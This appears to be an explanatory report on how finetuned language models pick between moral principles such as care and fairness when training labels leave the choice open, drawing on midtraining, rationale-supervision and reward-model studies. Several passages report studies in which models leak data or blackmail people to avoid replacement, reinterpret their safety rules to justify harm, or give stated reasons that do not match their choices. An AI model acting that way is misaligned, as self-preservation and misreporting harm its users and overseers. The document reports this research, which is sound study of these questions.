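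The classifier multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results to get a score, *s* = *w*_c × care + *w*_f × fairness. It gives "wrong" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a positive score means "wrong", a negative score means "permissible", and a score of 0 gives each verdict a probability of 50%.

The loss on both training cases is log(1 + e^−(*w*_c + *w*_f)). It depends only on the sum of the weights, so very different weights can give the same loss.

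| Weights (care, fairness) | Training loss | Score on Case 2 | Probability of "wrong" on Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.049 | −3 | 5% |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0.049 | 0 | 50% |
| (0, 3) | 0.049 | 3 | 95% |

The training procedure determines which of these the model learns. *Gradient descent* repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to how much the change would lower the loss. Both weights start at zero and have the same effect on the loss, so they stay equal as they grow. With a step size of 1, each weight is 0.5 after one step and about 0.77 after two. Case 2 is (−1, 1), so its score is *w*_f − *w*_c, which stays at 0. As training continues, the classifier grows more confident about Case 1 but stays at 50% on Case 2.

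If the care signal is doubled, the training cases become (2, 1) and (−2, −1), and their labels don't change. A change in the care weight now affects the score twice as much as the same change in the fairness weight, so gradient descent moves the care weight twice as far. After one step the weights are (1, 0.5), and they stay in that proportion. Case 2 is now (−2, 1), and its score is −2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = −1.5. The classifier gives "wrong" a probability of 18%, so it answers "permissible", as the care annotator would. If the fairness signal had been larger instead, the same labels would have produced "wrong". The annotators had no part in this result, since only the prominence of Mia's trouble in the input changed.

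The starting weights also matter. If the signals are again equal in size but the weights start at 0.2 for care and 0.5 for fairness, every training step adds the same amount to both weights, so the gap stays at 0.3. The classifier therefore gives "wrong" a probability of 57% on Case 2 before training and after a million steps.

One labelled incongruent case would break the tie, but the researcher would have to decide whose label to use. She could instead keep all 100 votes on Case 2, 53 for "permissible" and 47 for "wrong". The loss is lowest when the classifier gives "wrong" a probability of 47%, which it can do while still predicting the Case 1 verdict with certainty. It would then have learned how the panel divides, which is useful for describing a community but doesn't settle whether care or fairness should take priority.

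### Where the comparison with a language model stops

A language model has to compute any care or fairness signal from the words of the case, using what it learned in pretraining, instead of receiving these signals as inputs. Finetuning changes how the model computes them as well as how much weight they get, so the result in which the starting preference never moves need not hold for a real model.

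The size of a signal has no exact counterpart either. The closest is probably how easily the model can detect a feature in the text. If a case has three sentences about Mia's hard time and one clause about the other pupils, her need would be easier to detect than the inequality. If that is right, the people who write the cases could influence the model through the details they choose. Crowd workers wrote the short scenarios in ETHICS, and a writer who thinks in terms of care may well describe suffering at greater length. But that influence would come from the text of the cases, not from the verdicts.

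Developers also tend to use a more complicated procedure than plain gradient descent, such as AdamW, which rescales the change to each weight. In the example with the doubled care signal, this would keep the two weights roughly equal. Case 2 would still score below zero, because its care signal is −2.

The main difference is that the classifier can only weigh care against fairness, whereas a language model can learn rules that neither annotator holds. "Wrong if the case contains the word 'except'" fits the verdict on Case 1. So does "wrong if the school singles out a pupil by name", which would also classify Case 2 as wrong, though not for the fairness annotator's reason. The model might also use different rules for different cases, answering as the care annotator would about a bereaved pupil and as the fairness annotator would about a lazy one.

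### Identical data, different models

Researchers had seen real language models learn different rules before anyone applied the idea to moral labels. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) finetuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test items. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on items with swapped subjects and objects, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

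According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random starting values of the final layer, which outputs the label, and the random grouping of examples during training. The copies that failed behaved roughly as if they ignored word order. A rule that ignores word order and one that uses it can both do well on ordinary items, so which rule a copy learned depended largely on chance.

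The term "underspecification" became familiar a year later, when *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) presented the phenomenon as a problem for the whole field.

Newer and much larger models than BERT show something similar when the variation comes from pretraining. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining, mostly from OLMo3, whose developers have released both the checkpoints and the data. One test gives the model a list of solved arithmetic problems whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, and then asks for 68 − 60. "Do the arithmetic" and "add one to the last answer" both fit every example, so the examples are congruent, but the two rules give different answers to the final question, so it is incongruent.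 The version of OLMo3 with 32 billion parameters (internal numbers) got 81% of these questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens (word fragments) of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and about 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on common benchmarks were stable throughout.

Finetuning results also depended on the checkpoint. Wen and colleagues finetuned several checkpoints on code with security holes, which had made models behave badly on unrelated questions in earlier research. Some checkpoints became more likely to choose harmful answers, and others became slightly less likely. This resembles the classifier with different starting weights, except that here the same data had opposite effects on different checkpoints.

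These tests differ greatly from Mia's resit. In most of them one of the two rules is a mistake, whereas care and fairness are both respectable. A checkpoint that chose the better rule on one dataset often failed to on a similar one, so nobody could use the arithmetic test to predict a moral answer. Wen and colleagues also found that larger models choose the better rule more often. Still, the work makes it hard to assume that the training labels reliably determine a finetuned model's answer on an incongruent case.

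### The same cheeses, different values

Developers can try to influence the choice. *Midtraining* is an extra stage between pretraining and finetuning in which the model learns to predict additional documents. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (May 2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues used this stage to teach models about a *Model Spec*, a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave and why. They suspected that finetuning on examples of good behaviour often fails in new situations because the examples fit too many rules.

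Their simplest experiment comes closest to testing Case 1 and Case 2. The finetuning data were conversations in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences fit someone who values cheap and accessible things, someone who values American things, or someone who just has opinions about cheese.

The researchers wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same preferences, affordability in one and support for America in the other. They generated a set of documents about each spec and midtrained a separate Llama 3.1-8B base model, a small model with no chat training, on each set. Then they finetuned both models on the same cheese conversations.

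The two models learned different values. The model trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in areas that the cheese data never mentioned, including art, transport and fashion. The model trained on the pro-America documents endorsed more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. This held on average over four training runs with different seeds. Models trained on the documents and general chat data, but not the cheese conversations, showed the values less strongly, so the cheese data strengthened whichever values the documents had taught.

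How far this applies to moral labels depends on how explicit the documents were, and they were very explicit. The dataset card for *Model Spec Midtraining* lists 6,400 documents in the pro-America set. They include invented product reviews, podcast transcripts, audit reports and staff guidelines, all about an assistant called Llama that judges cheese by whether it represents American identity. About 1,400 are under the heading "Core Nationalistic Philosophy". The cheese conversations were ambiguous only to a model that hadn't seen these documents. A typical moral dataset comes with no such documents, although ordinary pretraining text contains plenty of arguments for both care and fairness.

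The researchers also didn't put the two values in direct conflict. They describe testing affordability on consumer items and pro-America values on political opinions. A choice between a cheap imported coat and an expensive American one would put the values in conflict. The two models would probably have chosen differently, but that would be a harder test of which value each had learned.

Even so, the experiment is good evidence for the main point. Two models trained on the same demonstrations learned different values because they had earlier been trained on different text.

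### Whether it helps to explain a rule

If a model can pick up the reason behind a preference from documents, explaining a rule might also help it apply the rule to new cases. Li and colleagues tested this with three specs that shared five core rules. The first only stated the rules. The second also explained the values behind each rule. The third instead broke each rule into many specific subrules, and was as long as the second. The amount of training data was the same for all three.

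The test put the model in charge of a company's email, where it discovered that the company might replace it. The model could try to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. Models trained on either of the longer specs misbehaved less than models trained on the bare rules. The researchers also looked for *policy misuse*, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful act.

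| Policy misuse after training on | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

The explanations did best, but subrules also helped, so part of the improvement may come from simply saying more about each rule.

A later paper, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), found almost no benefit from giving a model reasons for its rules. The researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on three constitutions with the same five rules. The first gave no reason for the rules, the second gave as the reason that the constitution assigned them, and the third used one rule, about supporting America, to justify the other four. The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules, using *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a model to earn higher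 scores. The three models came to break the rules to about the same extent. They also did about equally well on tests of honesty and harmful behaviour, both before and after this training.

When the researchers asked the models about their choices of cheese and company, the second model cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America. A model can evidently learn to state a particular reason without behaving differently on most tests.

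The two results don't flatly contradict each other. Khursheed and colleagues used only one small model, with one training run per constitution, and "America's lead in AI depends on trust" is a strange reason not to help someone build a weapon. A more natural reason might have had a larger effect. Their tests also mostly measured whether the models followed rules that all three constitutions shared. In those cases the different reasons support the same action, so there is little reason to expect different behaviour.

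### How long the effect lasts

After midtraining, developers usually train a model on a lot of other material, such as mathematics, coding and general conversation. In the two-input classifier, training cases that don't distinguish care from fairness don't change the starting preference. There is a fair amount of evidence that language models keep their starting preferences less reliably.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model. The researchers midtrained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well and another on 230,000 about AI systems that behave badly. A third copy had no extra documents. All three then had reasoning training on mathematics, code and similar tasks, but no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the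 copies differed in the expected order. But the damage from the bad examples tended to disappear with reasoning training, and on more realistic tests the two midtrained copies mostly scored about the same. On one benchmark, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AI did better.

This counts against the idea that documents reliably fix a model's values, but it is only indirect evidence about the later cheese experiment. OpenAI used stories about AI systems in general, not explanations of a particular model's preferences, and didn't follow them with examples that they could help the model interpret. OpenAI's researchers suggested that documents about a model's own spec might work better.

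*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reports tests of a 120-billion-parameter model that another team had midtrained on documents about a written constitution. The main test was a story in which the model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. Before any finetuning, the midtrained model blackmailed in 0% of runs, compared with 19% for a version without the constitutional documents. The figures were 31.5% and 37% after general finetuning, and 32.5% and 45% after reinforcement learning. With 400 runs for each model, the gap of 5.5 points after finetuning could be chance, but the gap of 12.5 points after reinforcement learning almost certainly isn't. The effect of the documents therefore shrank a lot but didn't disappear.

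*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a similar result for a moral value. It used documents to teach Llama 3.1 8B compassion for animals, but their advantage over other training disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning.

Khursheed and colleagues also list studies in which the effects of this sort of training lasted, including one where the effects of constitutional documents persisted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. They suggest that the effects may last when later training doesn't reward the opposite behaviour. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on unrelated instructions doesn't reward cruelty to animals.

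### The method on a commercial model

A team at Google DeepMind adapted Li and colleagues' approach to Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger model than the one in the cheese experiment. The team wrote a short list of good traits, midtrained the model on documents that described Gemini as having them, and finetuned it on conversations that displayed them. Finetuning improved behaviour on all four safety tests, which differed considerably from the training conversations. Midtraining improved behaviour on most of the tests and often added to the benefit of finetuning. The model's general abilities hardly changed.

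Midtraining was also hard to get right. The team spent many weeks without a positive result, and early versions of the model could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. With a dataset of moral verdicts, a model might likewise describe the care annotator's principle perfectly well and still not follow it on Case 2.

The most useful result for verdict labels came from a mistake in training a production model. The team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and wrote examples in which it did so. But the examples fitted "always ask for clarification" just as well as the intended rule, and the model began asking for clarification of questions like "What is 1+1?". The model learned a rule that nobody held, from data in which every label was right. Similarly, if every school that singles out a pupil in a moral dataset is in the wrong, a model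 could learn that singling out a pupil is always wrong, even if no annotator believes that.

### The missing experiment

A fairly simple experiment could test moral labels directly. A researcher would finetune a model on several hundred cases where care and fairness lead to the same verdict, without mentioning either principle, and then ask it about cases where they conflict. She would repeat the training with different seeds and with versions of the cases that describe Mia's trouble at different lengths. A search found no such study, though one may exist.

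The closest study of moral reasoning is probably *MoralReason* (2025). It adds utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethics reasoning to 680 ambiguous moral scenarios. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward a model both for reaching the decision a framework supports and for reasoning in that framework's terms. *MoralReason* reports that models can learn to apply a chosen framework to new scenarios. But because the training specifies which framework to use, this is evidence that a model can follow a principle it has been given. It doesn't show which framework a model would learn from verdicts that fit all three.

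*Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) finds that two small models predict moral judgments better when their finetuning also includes *moral foundations*, broad categories of moral concern such as care and fairness. This suggests that verdicts alone leave out useful information. It doesn't show what a model trained without these categories does when they support opposite verdicts.

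The cheese experiment is still the closest evidence of what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but it used a small model and very explicit documents. It doesn't show whether a current model would favor care or fairness on Case 2, or whether it would do so consistently.

A large model presumably already leans one way on Case 2 before finetuning, because it was trained on so much text about both need and equal treatment. Finetuning on congruent cases might leave that leaning unchanged, as in the classifier with equal signals, or might shift it if the cases emphasize one consideration more than the other. The model's accuracy on the stored labels would be the same either way, but the researcher could detect a shift by asking it about Case 2 before and after finetuning.

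## Training on reasons as well as verdicts

If verdicts alone don't settle Case 2, the obvious remedy is to train the model on the annotators' reasons as well (*rationale supervision*). In the cheese experiment, each model was trained on documents that gave one reason for its preferences. Case 1 is harder because its annotators gave two reasons, and the training method has to handle both.

Suppose 100 new annotators all judge Case 1 "wrong", and this time most cite fairness. Sixty write that the school treated the pupils unequally, and 40 write that it hurt Mia. Developers can use these rationales in four main ways, which can lead to different answers on Case 2, where only Mia gets a resit.

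### Predicting the reason alongside the verdict

The simplest design gives the model two outputs, one for the verdict and one for the reason. The training procedure adds up the penalties for both:

*L* = *L*_verdict + λ*L*_rationale.

The developer chooses λ, and a higher value makes the reasons count for more.

On Case 1, the verdict output moves towards 100% "wrong", and the reason output moves towards the shares in the data, 60% fairness and 40% care. The rationale loss on this case can't fall below 0.67 (−0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4), because no single prediction fits both groups of annotators.

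Suppose the two-input classifier gets a second output, with its own weights, that predicts the panel's reasons. The model learns how those reasons divide, but nothing in the loss connects the two outputs. The rationale loss changes only the new weights, so the verdict weights end up the same as they would have been without it, and the classifier is still at 50% on Case 2.

A language model computes the verdict and the rationale from the same internal representation of the text, so the rationale loss can indirectly affect the verdict. To predict "the school treated the pupils unequally", the model has to take the other pupils into account, even if the case mentions them in a single clause. That might make it less likely to leave out one of the two considerations, but it doesn't determine which should take precedence when they conflict.

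### Writing the reason first

In the second design, the model writes a rationale and then a verdict, and the verdict can depend on the rationale. If *x* is the case and *r* the reason, the probability of "wrong" is an average over the reasons the model might write:

*P*(wrong | *x*) = Σᵣ *P*(*r* | *x*) *P*(wrong | *x*, *r*).

In Case 1, both reasons lead to "wrong", so the verdict is the same whichever one the model writes. Suppose that in Case 2 the model still cites fairness 60% of the time and care 40% of the time, and always gives the verdict that follows from the reason it cites. Fairness leads to "wrong" and care to "permissible", so the probability of "wrong" is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

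A teacher who asks about Mia's resit therefore gets the verdict "wrong" three times out of five. Two teachers who ask separately get opposite verdicts 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Each sees one verdict with one coherent reason, and can't tell from the answer that the annotators gave conflicting reasons.

If the developer makes the model always choose its most likely output, it always cites fairness and answers "wrong". A model's *temperature* controls how strongly it favors its most likely outputs. A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results, so at a temperature of 1 the model samples in proportion to its original probabilities. At 0.1, which *MoralReason* used in its tests, a 60:40 choice that depends on a single word becomes about 98:2. Taking the most common of several answers also favors the more likely one. The majority of 11 independent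 answers would be "wrong" about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

The label on Case 1 hid a split in the annotators' reasons, and that split reappears in the model's answers to Case 2. Depending on a setting that the developer probably chose for other purposes, the model either always gives the majority's answer or chooses by chance. Majority rule is at least predictable, and chance gives the minority 40% of the answers. But the annotators never voted on Case 2, and the 60% is the share who gave a particular reason for their verdict on Case 1.

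The calculation also assumes that the model cites each reason as often on Case 2 as on Case 1, and that its verdict always fits the reason it cites. The model might cite fairness more often on Case 2, where nobody has hurt Mia. Annotators don't always follow their stated reasons. In the earlier invented panel, 80% of those who cited fairness on Case 1 and 25% of those who cited care judged Case 2 "wrong". A model that imitated them would answer "wrong" 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.25).

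### Naming the annotator or the principle

The third design also tells the model who is judging or which principle to apply. The model should answer "permissible" for Case 2 when asked to judge as the care annotator, and "wrong" when asked to judge as the fairness annotator. The conflict remains, but someone now has to choose an annotator or principle before asking.

Adding annotators' names to the training data doesn't help if the data contain only verdicts on congruent cases, because the two annotators gave the same verdict every time. The model also needs their rationales or some cases on which they disagree.

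*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) uses a dataset with plenty of disagreement, in which 23 annotators labelled 35,108 tweets. Most tweets had three or four sets of labels. For each of five moral foundations, such as care or authority, an annotator marked whether the tweet expressed the virtue, the corresponding vice, or neither. These labels describe what a tweet expresses, not whether an act is wrong, so they are only a rough parallel to moral verdicts.

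Ren and colleagues finetuned BERT with an added layer that had separate weights for each annotator. They tested how well it predicted individual annotators' labels on new tweets using an F1 score, which is high when a model finds most instances of a label with few false alarms. Ordinary BERT scored 62.6 out of 100. A version that could only adjust for how readily each annotator used each label scored 66.8, and a version with a full set of weights per annotator scored 72.8. Some of the improvement came from habits that have little to do with principles, such as marking almost anything as moral. When the researchers replaced the smaller version's adjustments with counts of how often each annotator used each label, it did about as well. The full version's larger gain suggests that it also learned how individual annotators respond to a tweet's content.

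That version did substantially worse than ordinary BERT when the researchers averaged its predictions for all 23 annotators into one label. The average annotator had labelled only about a seventh of the tweets, so many of the predictions were about topics the annotator had never seen. A chatbot also has a more basic problem, because a teacher who asks about Mia isn't one of the annotators, and the developer still has to decide whose verdict the teacher gets.

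Naming a principle avoids that problem. *MoralReason* trained a separate copy of a small model for each of its three frameworks. The rationales came from another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rather than from annotators. It reasoned through each scenario under each framework and picked an action. The frameworks agreed on about three-quarters of the 680 scenarios. The researchers reversed agreement filtering by keeping only the 171 on which the frameworks disagreed. They used 119 of these for training and 50 for testing.

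Each copy earned 3 points for choosing its framework's action and lost 1 for choosing the other. It also earned 0.3 points for each of the framework's keywords in its reasoning, up to 2 points. The researchers then scored how closely its choices on the 50 test scenarios matched each framework, with the three scores adding up to 1. Training raised the utilitarian copy's score for its own framework from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological copy's from 0.207 to 0.657. The copy trained on virtue ethics never improved on its starting score of 0.586.

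These figures are somewhat inflated because they are the best scores at any point in training, chosen on the same 50 scenarios. The deontological copy got worse after the halfway point. The formula also magnifies differences, so 0.964 doesn't mean that 96% of the choices were utilitarian. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to follow a named principle on new incongruent cases after training on about a hundred others. It is much weaker evidence that rewarding the reasoning helped, because no copy was rewarded only for its choices.

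### The rational agent and the moral agent

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) combined a named principle with reasons given before the answer. They finetuned two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 400 examples each. Every example described a game in which two players either cooperate or try to profit at the other's expense, worked through the payoffs and then gave the best strategy. For the "rational" copy, this was the strategy with the highest expected payoff for itself. The "moral" copy's best strategy gave equal weight to its own expected payoff and to what it would get if the other player followed the same strategy, a version of Kant's idea that people should act on rules everyone could follow.

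To avoid examples that fit several preferences at once, the researchers filtered 80% of them, keeping only games in which the intended preference recommended a different strategy from alternatives such as altruism. In this report's terms, most of the training cases were incongruent.

They then tested both copies on dilemmas about self-driving cars. When a car had to kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians, both copies said in all 200 runs that swerving to save the pedestrians was the moral choice. So did GPT-4o without the extra training. Lu and colleagues point out that these matching verdicts can't show whether the copies had learned different preferences.

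The copies did differ on a question about buying a car. The researchers asked each copy to imagine riding with a family member and to say, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to buy a car that saves as many lives as possible, even if that means sacrificing its passengers. The rational copy averaged 20 and the moral copy 66.

But it isn't clear that the two copies had learned the intended preferences. GPT-4o without the extra training also averaged 66 on this question, so the training may have changed only the rational copy. The rational copy's answers also don't look very self-interested. It was supposed to answer as if it were in the car, yet its answers showed almost no interest in a car that protects its passengers. When the other passenger was a coworker instead of a relative, it averaged 87.5 for the car that might sacrifice them both.

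The average of 20 is also misleading. The standard deviation of the answers was 40.1, which is possible with that average on this scale only if about 160 of the 200 runs answered 0 and about 40 answered 100. So even a model trained on a single explicit preference gave opposite answers to the same question in different runs.

### Rewarding the reasons

The fourth design uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for its reasons as well as its verdict. The best evidence comes from *reward models*, which developers use in training to judge a chatbot's answers. The ones discussed here read two answers, write an explanation and pick the better answer. Three papers from 2026 report that such models often pick the right answer for the wrong reasons.

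In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' explanations with critiques by human annotators. They classed the explanation as flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a small specialized model's. In their own training, a correct choice earned one point, plus a bonus if the explanation's main points resembled the human critique, and a wrong choice earned nothing. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 0.616 without the bonus. They report 0.648 with it, but the seven scores they list average 0.634, so the improvement was probably a little under two percentage points.

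In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) broke human explanations into separate points and counted how many of them a model also made. In one example, the models had to choose between two sets of advertisements for a game called Tips, with a 100-character limit. The human expert preferred the second set, partly because the first left out the game's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also preferred the second set, but for its emojis and clear labels.

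*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to list the differences between two answers, mark which ones matter, turn those into criteria and apply them. Both papers multiply the score for reasons by the score for the verdict, so a model earns nothing if either is completely wrong.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for verdict only | Reward for verdict and reasons |
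|---|---|---|---|
| Human points that the model also made (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Right verdicts without matching evidence (Chen and colleagues) | 10.8% | 22.5% | 4.6% |
| Accuracy of verdicts (Chen and colleagues) | 74.5% | 75.1% | 77.7% |

Rewarding only the verdict made the reasons worse, even though accuracy rose slightly in the second study. Part of the decline was that the model more often praised the winner without comparing it to the other answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that the share of such reasons rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding the reasons reversed this. But on creative writing, which wasn't part of the training, it raised the share of human points only from 24% to 25%.

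### Whose reasons count as right

All of these methods need a reference list of good reasons, which is a problem for Case 1. For their creative-writing test, Wang, Liu and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 350 samples and kept only the 207 on which they agreed. Chen and colleagues measured unsupported verdicts on pairs of answers where human annotators agreed, and had a language model write the reference reasons.

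This makes sense when the question is whether a model noticed that an advertisement was too long. But scoring a model against reasons that everyone accepts leaves out the conflicting reasons. If the reference for Case 1 mentioned only unequal treatment, a model that answered "wrong" because the school hurt Mia would count as having the right verdict but the wrong reason, even though 40 of the 100 annotators gave that reason.

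The developer could instead keep the annotators' own rationales and pick one at random as the reference each time. A model that always cites fairness would then match the reference 60% of the time and get an average reward of 0.6, while one that always cites care would average 0.4. Training to maximize reward will therefore move the model towards always citing fairness, although all three methods would slow this down by penalizing the model for moving too far from where it started. Training the model to imitate the rationales would keep the 60:40 split, but rewarding it for matching them gradually removes the minority's reason. On Case 2, the model would then answer "wrong" nearly every time, even at a temperature of 1.

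A model might do better by giving both reasons, depending on how the developer scores lists. Under the rule that Wang, Liu and colleagues use, a reason that matches a one-reason reference earns 1 point if the model lists it first and half a point if the model lists it second. Citing fairness and then care earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is more than citing fairness alone. Chen and colleagues count only as many of the model's items as the reference contains, to stop the model from padding its answers, so the second reason would earn nothing with a one-reason reference. The first rule seems better for Case 1, because it teaches the model that people object to the school's decision on two grounds, but it doesn't determine which ground should prevail in Case 2.

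### Whether the reason governs the verdict

A model can state a good reason without using it. Its verdict on Case 2 depends on its stated reason only if a care rationale makes it more likely to answer "permissible" than a fairness rationale does. On Case 1 both rationales should lead to "wrong", so a model that ignores its rationale can do as well as one that relies on it. The same is true of every other congruent case, so training on rationales for these cases does not determine whether the model's verdict depends on its reason.

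When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a model only for its reasons, it made final choices inconsistent with its reasoning, which is some evidence that a model's stated reasons don't always determine its choice. Multiplying the score for the reasons by the score for the choice gives the model an incentive to choose correctly, but this method still checks the two separately. A model that chose the right advertisement because of its emojis and then listed the expert's points would get full marks.

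The rational copy of GPT-4o is another example. Each of its training examples contained a calculation of the expected payoff of each opening move, followed by the choice of the higher one. After training, it opened by cooperating in every run of all six versions of the game. In one version, it did so even though, by its own estimates of how the other player would act, cooperating was worth about 27.5 points and refusing to cooperate about 50. Lu and colleagues suspect this happened partly because cooperation was the best opening move in many of the games they selected. The copy seems to have learned the most common answer instead of the calculation that produced it. But the test required a very short answer, and the copy might have done better if it could have written out the calculation.

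Chen and colleagues tried to build the link into their training examples. The model that wrote the criteria saw the list of differences but not the two answers, so it couldn't easily tailor the criteria to an answer it already favored. A developer could treat moral cases similarly by having one model state a principle from a list of the relevant facts and another apply it. But a model trained on these examples sees everything and writes its criteria and verdict in a single response, so the separation exists only in the training data.

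A more direct solution is to train on incongruent cases, with each annotator's reason and verdict included. Suppose Case 2 appears in the training data with 60 fairness rationales that lead to "wrong" and 40 care rationales that lead to "permissible". A model that ignores the rationales can't get its verdict loss on this case below 0.67, while one that uses them can get it close to zero, so training favors a model whose verdicts depend on the rationales. However, this links the verdicts only to the reasons annotators wrote down, which aren't always the reasons that led them to their verdicts.

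### Dropping or down-weighting mixed cases

A developer might prefer to avoid the problem by giving less weight to cases with mixed reasons or dropping them. For example, Case 1 might get a weight of 0.6 because 60% of its annotators gave the same reason.

Down-weighting cannot settle Case 2 if all the training cases are congruent, because care and fairness then have the same loss whatever the weights. It can help when some incongruent cases are labeled with the majority's verdict, because it reduces the majority's influence on the model. But the developer has to be able to recognize those cases, and could then keep both verdicts instead.

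Dropping cases can remove much of the data. The creative-writing test lost 41% of its samples to disagreement among three annotators, and many wrong acts are wrong for more than one reason. This approach would also discard Case 1, on which all 100 annotators agreed.

The remaining cases may also favor one side. Suppose that after the developer deletes the mixed cases, annotators object only on care grounds in 350 cases and only on fairness grounds in 150. In the two-input classifier, a care-only case is encoded as (1, 0) and changes only the care weight. If both weights start at zero, the first training step moves the care weight 2.3 times as far as the fairness weight, and the classifier labels Case 2 "permissible". The developer has in effect chosen care over fairness by deleting cases, probably without noticing.

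| Choice | Likely answer on Case 2 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Predict verdict and reason side by side | Could be either | Collecting reasons that may not affect the verdict |
| Write the reason first | "Wrong" 60% of the time, or always | Inconsistent answers, or none from the minority's side |
| Name the annotator or principle | Depends on the name | Somebody must choose, and the data need reasons or incongruent cases |
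| Reward the reasons | Usually the verdict of the commonest reason | Valid but less common reasons lose out |
| Down-weight mixed cases | Same as with verdicts alone, if all cases are congruent | Less influence for sound verdicts |
| Drop mixed cases | Depends on which cases remain | Fewer cases, and possibly a hidden bias |

Dropping a case is reasonable when the mixed reasons show that annotators understood the text differently or disagreed about the facts, as with Mia's move to a less demanding class. For a case like Mia's resit, naming the principle seems best for a chatbot that can explain itself, because it can tell the teacher that the offer is unfair to the other pupils on one view and a proper response to Mia's trouble on another. A moderation tool can only remove a post or leave it up, so its developer has to decide which principle takes priority, and should probably do so openly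 instead of leaving it to the temperature setting.

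## Testing a model where the reasons come apart

Developers usually test a finetuned model on a *held-out set*, cases from the same dataset that they kept out of training. If agreement filtering removed every case where care and fairness give different verdicts, the held-out set has none either. A model that follows care and a model that follows fairness can then both score 100%, however many cases the set contains. The harder test set in ETHICS doesn't solve this, because it also contains only cases people agreed on.

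Some incongruent cases may get through the filter, but they hardly affect the score. Suppose 10 of 1,000 held-out cases are incongruent and are labeled with the verdict that care gives. A model that follows fairness would score 99%, and one that follows care would score 100%. If ordinary mistakes bring both down to about 90%, a gap of one point could easily be due to chance. To find out which principle a model follows, a researcher has to write incongruent cases on purpose and report the results on them separately.

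### Building a test from one case

In Case 3, a manager reads an employee's private messages and passes on what he finds, and she suffers as a result. Annotators who count only harm and annotators who insist on permission both judge this wrong. The researcher first alters one feature of the case so that the verdict changes under only one of these principles.

Case 4, in which the manager finds nothing and tells no one, isn't quite good enough for this test because it differs from Case 3 in several ways. A model might answer "wrong" to Case 3 and "permissible" to Case 4 because the manager gossips in Case 3. Case 5 is a tighter version in which the manager still passes on what he finds, but the employee comes to no harm.

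A second edit reverses the verdict under the other principle. In Case 6, the employee suffers as in Case 3, but she had agreed that the manager could read her messages and pass them on. In Case 7, she had also agreed, but she comes to no harm.

| Case | Only harm counts | Only permission counts | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. No permission, she suffers | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
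| 5. No permission, no harm | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |
| 6. Permission, she suffers | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
| 7. Permission, no harm | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |

With only Cases 3 and 5, the researcher couldn't tell a model that follows the duty from one that answers "wrong" to everything. Case 7 distinguishes them. Case 6 distinguishes the duty from a rule that either suffering or a lack of permission makes the act wrong. That rule is probably closer to what most people believe.

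The verdicts in the table follow from the principles as the researcher stated them, so she still has to check them with people. She gives Cases 5 and 6 to annotators who condemned Case 3, grouped by the reason they gave. If the edits work, most of those who cited suffering will switch to "permissible" on Case 5, and most of those who cited permission will switch on Case 6. But half of those who cited suffering might still condemn Case 5, because the manager took a risk or because they don't believe the employee came to no harm. Case 5 would then fail to separate the principles these people hold, and the researcher should rewrite or drop it.

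A study in psychology shows why this check matters. In *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2020) asked 100 people to judge a set of dilemmas and to say which option had the better outcome and whether a moral rule favoured either. Other researchers had written two of the dilemmas. In the versions where the rule and the outcome were meant to favour the same option, 26% to 40% of participants chose the other one. Going by the participants' own view of the rules and outcomes, only 4% to 9% chose against both. Some had added options to the story, such as quarantining an infected student instead of giving her a drug that would kill her.

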